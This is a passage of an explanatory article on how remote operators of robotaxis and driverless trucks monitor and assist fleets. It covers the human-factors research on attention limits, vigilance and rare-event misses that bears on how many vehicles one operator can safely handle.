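# Cognitive load and decision support in control rooms for autonomous vehicles

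## What an autonomous-vehicle control room does

An autonomous-vehicle control room is an office from which people support vehicles that have no driver on board, such as robotaxis, shuttle buses and trucks. Each vehicle has an *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that drives it in ordinary traffic without help. An *operator* is a person in the control room who watches, advises or, more rarely, drives vehicles from a distance. An operator can look after several vehicles, whereas a safety driver in the front seat looks after one, and much of the economic case for driverless fleets rests on that saving. An operator with several vehicles also receives information from several streets at once.

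### A request, from stop to restart

A robotaxi may turn into a street where a work crew has set out cones in an odd pattern. Aurora (2026), a driverless-truck company, gave an "unusual road closure" as its example of a situation that calls for human judgement. Its account is one of seven that companies sent to US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The companies' procedures differ in detail but fit together into one sequence.

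An autonomous vehicle may stop because a sensor is blocked or because the only way forward would break a rule in its software, such as a ban on crossing a lane divider. *Smart Choices* (2023), by Motional, a robotaxi company in Las Vegas, gives both as typical causes. The automated driving system then sends a request to the control room, which at Motional includes a description of the situation and a proposed plan. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the operator first sees only a short message in a coloured window at the side of the screen, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Jalopnik's *It Takes An Army Of Engineers To Make Self-Driving Cars Actually Self-Drive*.

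Next, the operator has to work out what is happening on a street they were not watching. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the tools at the largest US robotaxi company: live feeds from the exterior cameras, a 3D view of what the car has detected, and a rewind control for reviewing what just happened. The request may be a simple question, such as which lane the cones close. The operator answers, and the software plans the driving. In harder cases, the operator tells the car to use a particular lane or draws a path for it. A Motional operator can approve the vehicle's own plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past the obstruction.

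A pedestrian may step off the kerb in the seconds it takes an operator to draw a path, so the vehicle checks the suggested path against its sensor data at the moment of moving and stays put if the way is not clear. Otherwise it drives off, and the operator is free for the next request. Motional wants the exchange to take seconds but accepts that a difficult scene may hold the vehicle for a minute. If remote help fails, someone has to go out to the vehicle.

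The vehicle's final check can catch a path that runs into something, but it is less clear that it catches a wrong fact. An operator who never steers the car can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre by misreading a picture. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies, points to a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an operator.

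### Monitoring, assistance and driving

*Remote monitoring* means watching vehicles to notice which of them need help. *Remote assistance* means giving a vehicle information or advice while its own system keeps driving. BSI (2023), the British standards body, includes advice to passengers and other road users under this heading, and excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. *Remote driving* means steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from a distance, in real time. (Many people call this "teleoperation". FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, avoids the word because writers use it inconsistently.)

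The robotaxi at the cones needed only assistance, not remote driving. The difference matters most for timing, because a remote driver must react fast enough to avoid a collision and an assistant does not. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Motional reported exactly that delay for information travelling from vehicle to operator, but its operators don't drive, and their sessions mostly concern vehicles that are stopped or moving slowly. The office found no research or federal standard on how much delay is acceptable for assistance.

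All seven companies that answered the senator used remote assistance in early 2026. Remote driving was rare. Aurora and May Mobility, which runs shuttles, gave their operators no way to steer. Waymo had a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had used it only in training. Tesla described the widest powers in its letter. Its operators could move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot its systems, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

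Companies differed more in how their operators monitored vehicles. Zoox told the senator that its operators monitor the fleet and give guidance when a vehicle requests it. Tesla's operators watched a queue of requests and could not connect to a car at will. Waymo's operators did not watch vehicles and waited in a shared pool for the next request. "Operator" therefore covers jobs with rather different demands, and findings about one may not apply to another.

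### Who does the work, and what reaches the desk

Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?*, proposed a division of labour for future German control centres. They drew on earlier studies and a workshop with developers because they had no working centres to observe. In their scheme a *coordinator*, whom they call a dispatcher, monitors the fleet, puts vehicles into service and takes them out, talks to passengers and authorities, and documents incidents. When a vehicle meets a situation it can't handle, the coordinator passes the request to a second person, who approves a manoeuvre, specifies a different one or drives the vehicle remotely. This second job combines the roles of *assistant* and *remote driver*. If neither person can solve the problem, the coordinator looks after the passengers and sends a replacement vehicle, and a *field crew* goes out to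 make repairs.

The roles are split because they require different skills. Coordinators need to keep many processes in order. Assistants and remote drivers need to cope with sudden stress after what may be a long quiet period, and to understand a distant scene using only cameras, maps and vehicle data. The split also means that one person must hand over to another who has not been following the situation. Schwindt and colleagues found that researchers had barely studied when this handover should happen or what information should go with it.

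Companies divide the work differently. Waymo certifies each assistant for particular kinds of request, from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. Its senior Event Response Team handles collisions, which includes speaking to the police and the rider, arranging a tow and collecting data for regulators. Its roadside crews retrieve cars that cannot continue. Zoox's guide for emergency responders (2025) describes a support team that comes to the scene and carries company badges.

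A *traffic stream* is the continuous information arriving from one vehicle or place. It takes several forms, and a busy desk may receive all of these:

| Form | What arrives | What the operator needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Live or rewound pictures from a vehicle's cameras, sometimes with a drawing of what it has detected | Reading the scene |
| Map position | Where each vehicle is and where it is going | Seeing which other vehicles are heading for the same trouble |
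| Vehicle status | Speed, faults, doors, quality of the connection | Judging whether the vehicle can move |
| Alerts | Requests for help, fault messages, collision warnings | Choosing what to look at first |
| Rider calls | Questions, complaints, reports of illness | Reassuring people, or getting their help with a jammed door |
| Road-authority notices | Closures, roadworks, accidents, severe weather | Rerouting vehicles before they get stuck |
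| Emergency services | Calls from police, fire and ambulance crews | Clearing a path, or sending help to a crash |

Operators do not all receive the same information. Motional's assistants have no access to cabin cameras or sound, while Tesla's can talk with riders. The amount of each type of information also grows differently as a fleet expands. Each extra vehicle adds its own video, position, status and alerts, whereas a closure notice arrives once but may concern ten vehicles, which a person or software must then identify.

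### The fleet's control room and the road authority's

Road authorities ran control rooms long before driverless vehicles existed. Staff in a conventional road traffic centre watch roads through cameras and sensors, and influence all the traffic at once with signs, speed limits, closures and broadcast warnings. They have no fleet, so they cannot look through a particular car's cameras or tell it which lane to take. Staff in a fleet's control room can do both for their own vehicles, but have no power over the road. Each group has information the other needs, and a series of Swedish projects tried to connect them.

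Drive Sweden's *Autonomous Driving Aware Traffic Control* (2019) describes a system that Volvo Cars, Ericsson, the software firm Carmenta, the national road administration and the city of Gothenburg demonstrated in 2017. Volvo sent a central traffic cloud a map of the roads where it permitted automated driving. The map covered Gothenburg's ring motorway, simplified from more than 1,000 segments to 17. The cloud gathered the road administration's notices of closures, blockages and roadworks, added weather data, and sent Volvo advice whenever a problem affected one of those segments. Volvo's desk then allowed or revoked automated driving there, informed the vehicles, and reported the decision back so that both desks showed the same picture. Volvo made the decision because it took responsibility whenever a car drove itself.

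Much less information flowed the other way. To protect privacy, Volvo would not reveal where an individual car had stopped and would alert the cloud only to clusters of stops, such as three within three kilometres and three minutes. Under that rule, the robotaxi at the cones would not appear on the road authority's screen because it stopped alone. The partners acknowledged that nobody had used the platform in real operation and that its benefits had been analysed only on paper.

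*Automated Vehicles Traffic Control Tower (AVTCT)* (2018), from KTH ITRL, a transport laboratory in Stockholm, describes a second project's demonstration with two model cars on a closed loop. One car stopped and blocked the road. Someone telephoned the operator about an accident. The traffic software marked the incident as a pink line on the map and displayed a notice, then sent the remote-control station a warning that gave the type of event, its probability, its severity on five levels, and its start and end times. As the second car approached, it switched off its self-driving mode, stopped, and signalled that it needed remote control. The operator drove it round the obstruction, and it resumed driving itself.

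The researchers used a simulation tool to create the accident and reported no measurements of how the operator coped, so the demonstration is mainly evidence that the messages can be sent and received. It also shows how quickly different forms of information accumulate. Information about a single stopped car reached the control room as a telephone call, a line on a map, a notice and a signal from another vehicle. That is no burden with two cars on a loop. The laboratory's designer also drew up plans for a full-size room, based on railway practice, in which twelve desks face one giant screen.

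In *Automated Vehicle Traffic Control Tower 2*, from the follow-up project, Bin, Jiang and colleagues define a road vehicle control tower as a human-supervised organisation that uses services outside the vehicle to monitor vehicles in real time and "affect" how they operate. They chose "affect" over "control" because some towers own no vehicles. In their proposed division of work, a road traffic manager sets rules and dynamic speed limits, issues warnings and draws geofences, which are boundaries on a digital map that change what vehicles may do inside them. Fleet towers assign vehicles to journeys, propose routes and step in when a vehicle gets stuck. After an accident, the road traffic manager notifies the tower responsible for an approaching vehicle. Software or an operator there plans a new route, and the tower warns the logistics company of a possible delay.

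### Cognitive load and situation awareness

*Cognitive load* is the demand a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory, which holds the information they are using at the moment. Researchers who measure it usually call it workload. Their standard tool is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. In the original version, people also compare the scales in all fifteen possible pairs and choose which mattered more in each. Those choices determine how much each scale counts in the average. Many studies skip that step and report the unweighted mean.

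*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley distinguished these three parts, which can fail separately. An operator may see traffic cones without understanding that they close the left lane. Or the operator may understand that but not anticipate that a bus behind the robotaxi is about to pull out into the only free lane.

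One way to measure awareness is again to ask. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, has people rate ten aspects of a situation from 1 to 7 and adds the ratings into three totals: the demands on attention (*D*), the supply of attention they had to give (*S*), and their understanding (*U*). The score is

*SART* = *U* − (*D* − *S*).

SART is inexpensive and works in both real control rooms and laboratories. However, people cannot lower their ratings for something they never noticed, so an operator who has missed a stalled vehicle may report excellent understanding. The formula also includes demand, so SART partly measures workload.

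Endsley's alternative is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask participants questions with known answers, such as which vehicles have stopped, why one of them stopped and which will reach the closure next. Researchers then compare the replies with the simulator's data, which can reveal gaps in awareness that self-ratings miss. The method interrupts the task and can't be used with live traffic, which nobody can freeze. Participants who have already been asked the questions once may also start watching for whatever they expect to be asked next.

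Workload and awareness can vary independently. An operator can work very hard and still follow everything, or be comfortable and miss a vehicle in trouble, so a low NASA-TLX workload score alone is weak evidence of safety.

Designers and regulators can reduce overload in the control room in three main ways, which can be combined. They can assign fewer vehicles to each operator, and in some places the law limits the number. They can have vehicles request help when they need it, so that operators do not have to watch them all. They can also redesign the displays and controls so that operators have less to take in and less to do for each vehicle.

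## Why people lose track of many traffic streams at once

Much of the information control-room operators receive is visual, and a person can look closely at only a small area at a time. An operator with many screens therefore leaves most of them unwatched at any moment. Even on the screen they are watching, people miss, forget or confuse things, for reasons psychologists have studied since the 1940s.

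### How often each screen gets a look

Suppose an operator gives each screen 2 seconds, including the time needed to move to the next one. A full scan of *n* screens then takes

*T* = 2*n* seconds.

Suppose also that a cue, such as a police officer waving a robotaxi back, stays visible for *d* seconds and may begin at any point in the scan. The operator sees it if the scan returns to that screen before the cue ends, which happens with a probability of about

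*P* = min(1, *d*/*T*).

For a cue that lasts 8 seconds, the formula gives these values:

| Screens | Full scan | Probability of seeing the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 seconds | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 seconds | 0.80 |
| 9 | 18 seconds | 0.44 |
| 16 | 32 seconds | 0.25 |
| 30 | 60 seconds | 0.13 |

Operators watching more than four screens catch no more cues than they would with four. If each screen shows one cue an hour, an operator catches four an hour on average with either five or thirty screens, missing one with five and 26 with thirty.

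The 2 seconds and 8 seconds are only illustrations, and the calculation leaves out several things that help real operators. Peripheral vision picks up movement on neighbouring screens, experience teaches people which screens to check more often, and an alert can draw their eyes to the right place at any point in the scan. But the formula overestimates operators by assuming that anyone who looks at a cue notices and understands it.

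People who watch real banks of screens become less accurate as screens are added, but not steadily. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) describes a 1973 experiment in which Tickner and Poulton asked people to watch several pictures from a prison at once for suspicious events. The viewers detected 83% of the events with 4 monitors, 84% with 9 and 64% with 16. Accuracy may have held up with 9 monitors because the events lasted long enough or involved enough movement to catch the eye.

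A survey of 11 security control rooms found between 27 and 520 cameras per operator, with up to 175 pictures on display at the same time. In separate interviews, only half of the operators said they felt comfortable watching as many as four screens at once.

Stainer and colleagues fitted eye-trackers to two police operators in Dundee to see how they used so many pictures. About 100 cameras fed a wall of 47 monitors, and each operator also had a desk monitor that could show any one camera. Both spent more than 90% of their time on the desk monitor, and one never looked at the wall in two of three 15-minute recordings. On average, one operator stayed with a camera for 27 seconds and the other for 62. At 27 seconds each, checking five vehicles in turn would take more than two minutes.

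These operators did not scan the cameras evenly, and their choices depended on the time of day. They never looked at some night-club cameras in the morning or afternoon, but gave them a large share of their looks at night. The researchers observed only two operators and did not measure what they missed. Watching this way makes operators more likely to see trouble where they expect it and less likely to see it elsewhere. The strategy suits night-clubs, which stay in one place, better than robotaxis, which can get stuck on streets that have never caused a problem before.

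### Following moving vehicles

A fleet map avoids some of the scanning by putting every vehicle in one view, but the operator then has to follow several moving dots at once. *A critical systematic review of the Neurotracker perceptual-cognitive training tool* describes the classic test of this ability, devised by Pylyshyn and Storm. They showed people ten crosses moving along random paths for 7 to 15 seconds. Participants kept their eyes on a central square while tracking one to five of the crosses as targets, and pressed a key if a target flashed. They made errors on 2% of flashes with one target and 14% with five.

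Researchers at first took this as evidence of a fixed capacity of about four objects. Later experiments found that the limit depends on speed. People can follow eight or nine slow objects but perhaps only one fast one, according to a summary in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* (Adamian, Akalan and Andersen, 2026).

Their own experiment separated two reasons why tracking gets harder, faster movement and more targets. Seventeen people followed four of eight discs, and identified all four correctly on 97% of trials at the slowest speed, 90% at medium speed and 82% at the fastest. The targets flickered at a different rate from the other discs, so electrodes on the scalp could pick up the brain's response to each group separately. On the trials people got right, the extra response to the targets was as strong at high speed as at low speed.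 The same laboratory had found earlier that this extra response weakens when people follow more targets. Adding a vehicle, unlike faster movement, therefore seems to reduce the attention available for the others.

Vehicles move slowly across a city map, so an operator can probably follow more than four of them. But the operator also needs to know which vehicle is which, and people are much worse at that. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* cites an experiment by Pylyshyn in which people tracked objects for ten seconds. They then picked out the targets with 70% accuracy but told them apart with only 30% accuracy. A label beside each vehicle on the map removes the need to remember which is which, provided the operator reads it before acting.

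### Looking without noticing

An operator may look straight at a screen and still miss something unexpected on it while attending to something else. Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked 192 people to count basketball passes in a short film. Partway through, either a person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked through the game. Of the viewers shown the gorilla, 56% missed it, and 35% of those shown the woman missed her.

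Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, tried something similar with security footage. They tested 84 soldiers who monitored surveillance cameras as part of their duties and 87 civilians with no such experience. Each viewer watched a single, clear picture of an alley and described anything suspicious aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground. While a group of actors staged a quarrel, a drug deal and a bicycle theft, another woman entered at the back for nine seconds. Some viewers were shown a version in which she put down a parcel, and others a version in which she was dressed as a pirate, with a parrot.

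In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% failed to report the pirate and 55% failed to report the woman with the parcel. All 20 people in a separate group who were asked to look out for the woman found her. Missing her is more worrying for a control room, because finding suspicious parcels was part of the viewers' job. The soldiers did no better than the civilians. Viewers who had watched the alley for 43 minutes did no worse than those who had watched for 2, so tiredness does not explain the failure.

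Some viewers had noticed a person but could not describe her correctly, including one who reported a man with a saxophone. When the researchers counted any mention of a background figure as a success, the overall proportion who missed her fell from 66% to 39%.

The word "blindness" may overstate what happens. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with about 25,000 people in total. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side for a fifth of a second. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of this group chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Further experiments included people who were shown no extra object, and found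 that participants were generally reluctant to say they had noticed something without good evidence.

The correction suggests that some misses occur because operators don't report something they half-noticed. It also suggests that operators need an easy way to check these faint impressions, which don't help the vehicle unless the operator acts on them.

Operators can also miss changes when they move between screens. In the 1990s, Ronald Rensink and colleagues alternated two versions of a photograph with a brief blank between them, and people often needed many alternations to find even a large difference, an effect known as *change blindness*. The movement caused by a change normally draws the eye, but the blank hides it. An operator who looks at another vehicle for ten seconds also misses that movement, so they may not notice a newly opened door or a fallen cone when they look back.

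### Rare trouble and long watches

Nearly everything an operator sees is ordinary traffic, and people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this with simulated luggage screening. Näsholm and colleagues report that Wolfe's participants missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

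A person can miss a target because they can't tell it from its surroundings, or because they want more evidence before reporting it. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the proportion of real targets that a person reports and *F* the proportion of harmless scenes that they report by mistake. The function *z* converts each proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

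*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

measures *sensitivity*, the ability to tell targets from other things, and

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

measures the *criterion*, or how much evidence the person requires. An operator who reports 84% of real problems and 16% of harmless scenes has a *d′* of about 2 and a *c* of 0. If the same operator becomes stricter and reports 50% of real problems and 2.3% of harmless scenes, *d′* is still about 2 but *c* has risen to 1. This operator can tell trouble from normal traffic as well as before, and now misses half of it.

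Rarity appears to cause misses mainly by making people less willing to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter, by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, showed no reliable change. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, probably because repeated confirmation that nothing was there taught them to expect nothing. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower than 1.80.

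People can miss even obviously dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed how drivers judged whether dashcam clips called for immediate action. With feedback after every clip, drivers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in 50%. Without feedback, the overall effect was much smaller. The clips lasted a third of a second, far less time than an operator would have, so the size of the effect may be different in a control room.

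Most attempts to undo the effect have had little success. Wolfe's group tried seven methods, including working in pairs and forcing people to slow down, but only one made people find more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That method, which used short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, also produced more false alarms.

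The study of long watches began with a similar problem in 1943, when the British air force commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate had clearly fallen after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but that urging people to concentrate had no effect.

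Psychologists still disagree about what declines. See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found a substantial average loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in these experiments make hardly any false alarms. If *F* is already near zero, it cannot fall much further when a person becomes stricter. Only *H* falls, so the formula shows a loss of *d′* that has not happened. More recent analyses point to lapses, in which people stop attending for a while. Dewis, Hout and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about rare targets from an experiment with 60 people (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

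The dispute matters in practice because clearer instructions about when to report something may help an operator who has become too strict, but will do little for one whose attention has drifted and who needs a break or a change of task. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover every case, and that seems the safest assumption for a control room too.

### Switching and resuming

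An operator who does notice trouble has to switch attention from one vehicle to another. *Multitasking* describes a standard method, developed by Rogers and Monsell, for measuring the effect of changing tasks. People do two simple tasks in the order AABBAABB, so that the task changes on every second trial. For example, they might judge the colour of two shapes and then the outline of the next two. The *switch cost* is the extra time people take, or the extra errors they make, on trials where the task changes. People are also slower on trials where the task repeats than they are when they have only one task to do, and this difference is called the *mixing cost*.

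Stephen Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003) concluded that people respond substantially more slowly, and usually less accurately, right after switching tasks. Time to prepare reduces this effect but does not remove it. Part of the reason is that the previous task's rules stay active for a while.

In the laboratory the delay is usually a fraction of a second, which matters little when a robotaxi is standing still. But these experiments measure the delay caused by changing rules. An operator who switches between two robotaxis that both need a path round some cones changes the scene but keeps the same rules, while one who switches from monitoring a fleet to driving one vehicle changes both. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, notes that researchers have identified the effect of switching between vehicles as something to investigate. The laboratory figures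 cannot substitute for that research because they do not include the time it takes to understand a new street.

Returning to an earlier vehicle also takes time. *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning* found that people following a step-by-step procedure needed 3.7 seconds to resume after long interruptions and 2.0 seconds after short ones. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* found delays of only 0.5 to 0.6 seconds, which depended on when the interruption came, not on how long it lasted. Unlike traffic, the task in both experiments stayed as people had left it.

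Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, asked 110 people to follow five red dots among seven black ones. On some trials the dots disappeared for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while participants checked sums. The dots kept moving while hidden, and all of them were black when they reappeared. After 30 seconds, people found an average of 2.53 of their five dots, compared with 2.08 expected from guessing alone. The dots moved slowly, and even the fastest could cross only about a third of the display in 30 seconds.

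People with better working memory found more dots after interruptions of every length. After the 15- and 30-second interruptions, people who were quick at visual search resumed sooner. This fits the idea that after a long gap people stop relying on memory and rebuild the situation from what they can see. Operators have labels, a map and, at Waymo, a rewind control to help them do this, rather than just identical black dots. Rebuilding still takes time, though, and operators aren't watching other vehicles while they do it.

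One influential theory, *memory for goals*, explains why the old situation can interfere with the new one. According to the theory, people act on whichever intention is most active in memory. When they are interrupted, their original intention fades, and they need a reminder to bring it back. After they return to the first task, the intention from the interrupting task takes a while to fade, and in the meantime they may act on it by mistake.

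### When there is too little to do

An operator's job can have too little work in it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, made the classic case for this in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Mackworth had already shown that people are poor at watching something that hardly ever changes. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and operators have to do it in the situations that the designers could not handle. The operator of a highly automated system therefore needs more training, even though there is less to do on an ordinary day.

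Bainbridge also argued that operators need a feel for what the system is currently doing. People who ran industrial processes by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop it. An operator who takes over suddenly in an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

Researchers call people in this position *out of the loop*. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which a computer gave people different amounts of help with their decisions and then failed. People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves afterwards. They took in the basic information about as well as people who worked manually, but understood it less well. The effects were smaller with partial automation, which left people some part in the decision.

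Monitoring can also exhaust an operator who has little to do. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reviews one family of theories that attributes the vigilance decrement to overload, on the grounds that sustained attention is itself demanding and stressful.

Bainbridge's argument applies more to some control rooms than others. Waymo's operators only answer requests, so they don't have to monitor traffic for long periods, but each request comes from a street they have not been following. They may get plenty of practice at answering common questions, but they get much less at rare tasks, such as moving a stopped car off a fast road. Quiet periods also reduce an operator's workload less than they seem to if the operator has to learn the whole situation when a response is most urgent.

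### Three different errors

The robotaxi from the previous section is waiting at the cones, and its operator is also monitoring several other vehicles. The most obvious risk is that the operator misses something important, such as a police officer waving the car back. They may be looking at another screen, or at the right screen but concentrating on the cones. Near the end of a quiet shift, they may also have stopped looking carefully.

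An operator can also see a traffic officer but misread the scene, taking a signal to stop for a signal to go. This is more likely when the operator has just switched from another vehicle and missed what happened before. Separate screens add to the difficulty. *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* cites earlier work suggesting that people treat each screen in a bank separately because the pictures do not join up. An operator may not realise that two vehicles are showing opposite sides of the same accident.

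Extra load can impair understanding even when people keep trying. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared people monitoring autonomous ground vehicles with people monitoring aerial ones. Those monitoring aerial vehicles reported a higher workload and lower situation awareness. On SART, a self-rating scale, they reported greater demand and poorer understanding, but no matching drop in the attention they had available.

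The remaining error is to apply one vehicle's situation to another. Suppose an operator finds that a bus blocking one robotaxi has broken down, and tells the car it may pass. Half a minute later a second robotaxi asks about a stopped bus, but this one is letting children off. The requests look alike and the first answer is still fresh in the operator's memory, so the operator may let the second car pass too. Pylyshyn's participants made a simpler version of this mistake: they knew which objects they were following but not which was which. This evidence is indirect, since vehicles have names and his objects did not. But the error would be dangerous, because an operator who has confused two vehicles gives a confident wrong answer that the vehicle's final check may not catch, whereas one who has seen nothing usually does nothing.

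### Do trained operators do better?

Training helps only a little with the basic limits of attention. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues, which Näsholm and colleagues describe, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for signs of cancer failed to report a picture of a gorilla in the scans. All of the untrained participants missed it. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how the rarity of targets affected their searching.

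Familiarity with what they are watching seems to help people more than general practice at watching. People who had played basketball for over ten years were more likely than novices to notice the gorilla among the players. The soldiers in the alley experiment averaged about 250 hours of monitoring experience, but that is only six or seven weeks of full-time work, and it came from military footage. A robotaxi operator who spends a year on the same city's streets may learn much more about what is normal there. *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking* also mentions evidence of tracking expertise among radar operators.

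Unlike the participants in these experiments, control room operators can zoom in, replay a scene or ask a colleague, and they usually have more than a third of a second. But their work is harder in other ways, since Näsholm's viewers had one screen with a good picture and no telephone calls. The percentages from these experiments therefore don't reliably predict performance in any particular control room. The direction of the effects is more reliable, because the same failures appear in soldiers, radiologists and baggage screeners. To measure the size of these effects in remote operation, researchers have to test the job itself, as they did in the Coventry experiment on capacity and the German Aerospace Center's work on load and situation awareness.

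## The case for giving each operator only a few vehicles

Training and better displays can change where operators look, but an operator still cannot study two streets closely at the same time. People who favour giving each operator only a few vehicles therefore argue that each extra vehicle takes attention from the others, however good the screens are, and that assigning fewer vehicles is the surest way to protect attention.

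*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), a review from Coventry University, makes a broader argument for caution. It first addresses an assumption behind many industry plans, that a company can move the safety driver from the vehicle to a desk and then assign that person more vehicles. Some commercial plans have one operator supervising more than 30.

The Coventry researchers reply that the desk job is fundamentally different from the safety driver's. A safety driver feels the car brake, can turn round to look at a cyclist, and has only one street to watch. An operator sees the street over a connection that adds delay and may fail, and has to divide attention among several vehicles. According to the review, operators therefore have poorer situation awareness and a higher cognitive load, and are less able to intervene in time. If so, a safety driver's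 good record is weak evidence that the same person could look after 30 vehicles from an office.

The review concludes that commercial ambitions increasingly exceed what may be appropriate for operators. It calls on the industry to move from asking "Can we teleoperate?" to asking "Under what conditions should we?", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to give each operator more vehicles.

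They match known human limitations to the tasks that companies propose to do remotely, and debate which roles to keep developing and which to constrain or avoid. Delay is most serious for remote driving and least serious for remote assistance to a stopped vehicle. Remote monitoring of a large fleet would suffer from divided attention even with a perfect connection.

Others agree with the review about where the burden of proof should lie. In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations Centers*, a report from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) want companies to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it adds no safety risk. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, objects to companies' letters telling Senator Markey that their computer is responsible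 for safety. He thinks the letters wrongly imply that the operator is not, and points to the robotaxi that passed a school bus after an operator's mistake.

This is a stronger argument against assuming that 30 vehicles are safe than for any particular lower number. A review of human limitations can show why performance should get worse as vehicles are added, but not how many vehicles a company should give each operator, because that depends on what the operator has to do for each one.

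### Separating watching from acting

An operator who draws a path for one robotaxi stops watching the rest. One proposed solution is for a monitor to hand any vehicle in trouble to a colleague, who can concentrate on it while the monitor keeps watching the rest of the fleet.

The German scheme with a coordinator and an assistant, described earlier, works this way. Schwindt and colleagues expected coordinators to belong to one fleet, while the people who intervene might work for an outside service that several fleets could call on. They allowed that, if requests were frequent, coordinators might approve a vehicle's proposed manoeuvre themselves and hand over only the harder cases. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) similarly divided the tasks they found in the literature between a remote operator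 and a fleet manager, then listed the remote operator's driving-related tasks in order, with the vehicle's state at each stage.

Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, tested the monitor's role in this arrangement. They asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles driving around Coventry, in separate 15-minute trials. Each vehicle had its own section of a 50-inch screen, with a video feed, a message explaining any stop and a timer showing how long the stop had lasted. Participants only had to decide which vehicles to assign to another operator, not help the vehicles themselves. They monitored best with five to seven vehicles.

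Participants who watched only three vehicles, however, tended to micromanage, and handed over vehicles that needed no help. In a further analysis of the same experiment, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) found that people became more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary handovers happened while passengers were getting in or out. Participants could not see inside the vehicle, and one said that as time passed without news, a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction.

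An operator can have too few vehicles as well as too many. Someone with little to monitor may send a colleague many false alarms, each of which takes that colleague away from a vehicle that does need help.

The second operator was imaginary, so the experiment did not test the colleague's half of the work, including how long the colleague would need to understand the scene and what might go wrong in the handover. Dividing the work does not necessarily save staff either. The researchers gave each vehicle roughly one situation every ten minutes that was meant to tempt the monitor to intervene, or about 30 an hour for five vehicles. If the monitor passed them all on and each took two minutes to resolve, the colleague would be busy for the whole hour, and two people would be looking after five vehicles. Such situations may be much rarer in a real fleet, in which case one colleague could serve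 several monitors.

Another result suggests that the monitor may add little. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested it and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not. A monitor who mostly passes on the vehicle's requests could be replaced by a direct line from the vehicle to the colleague. The monitor adds value in the remaining cases, when a vehicle fails to detect that it is in trouble, but people are prone to miss such rare events.

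### What the rules require

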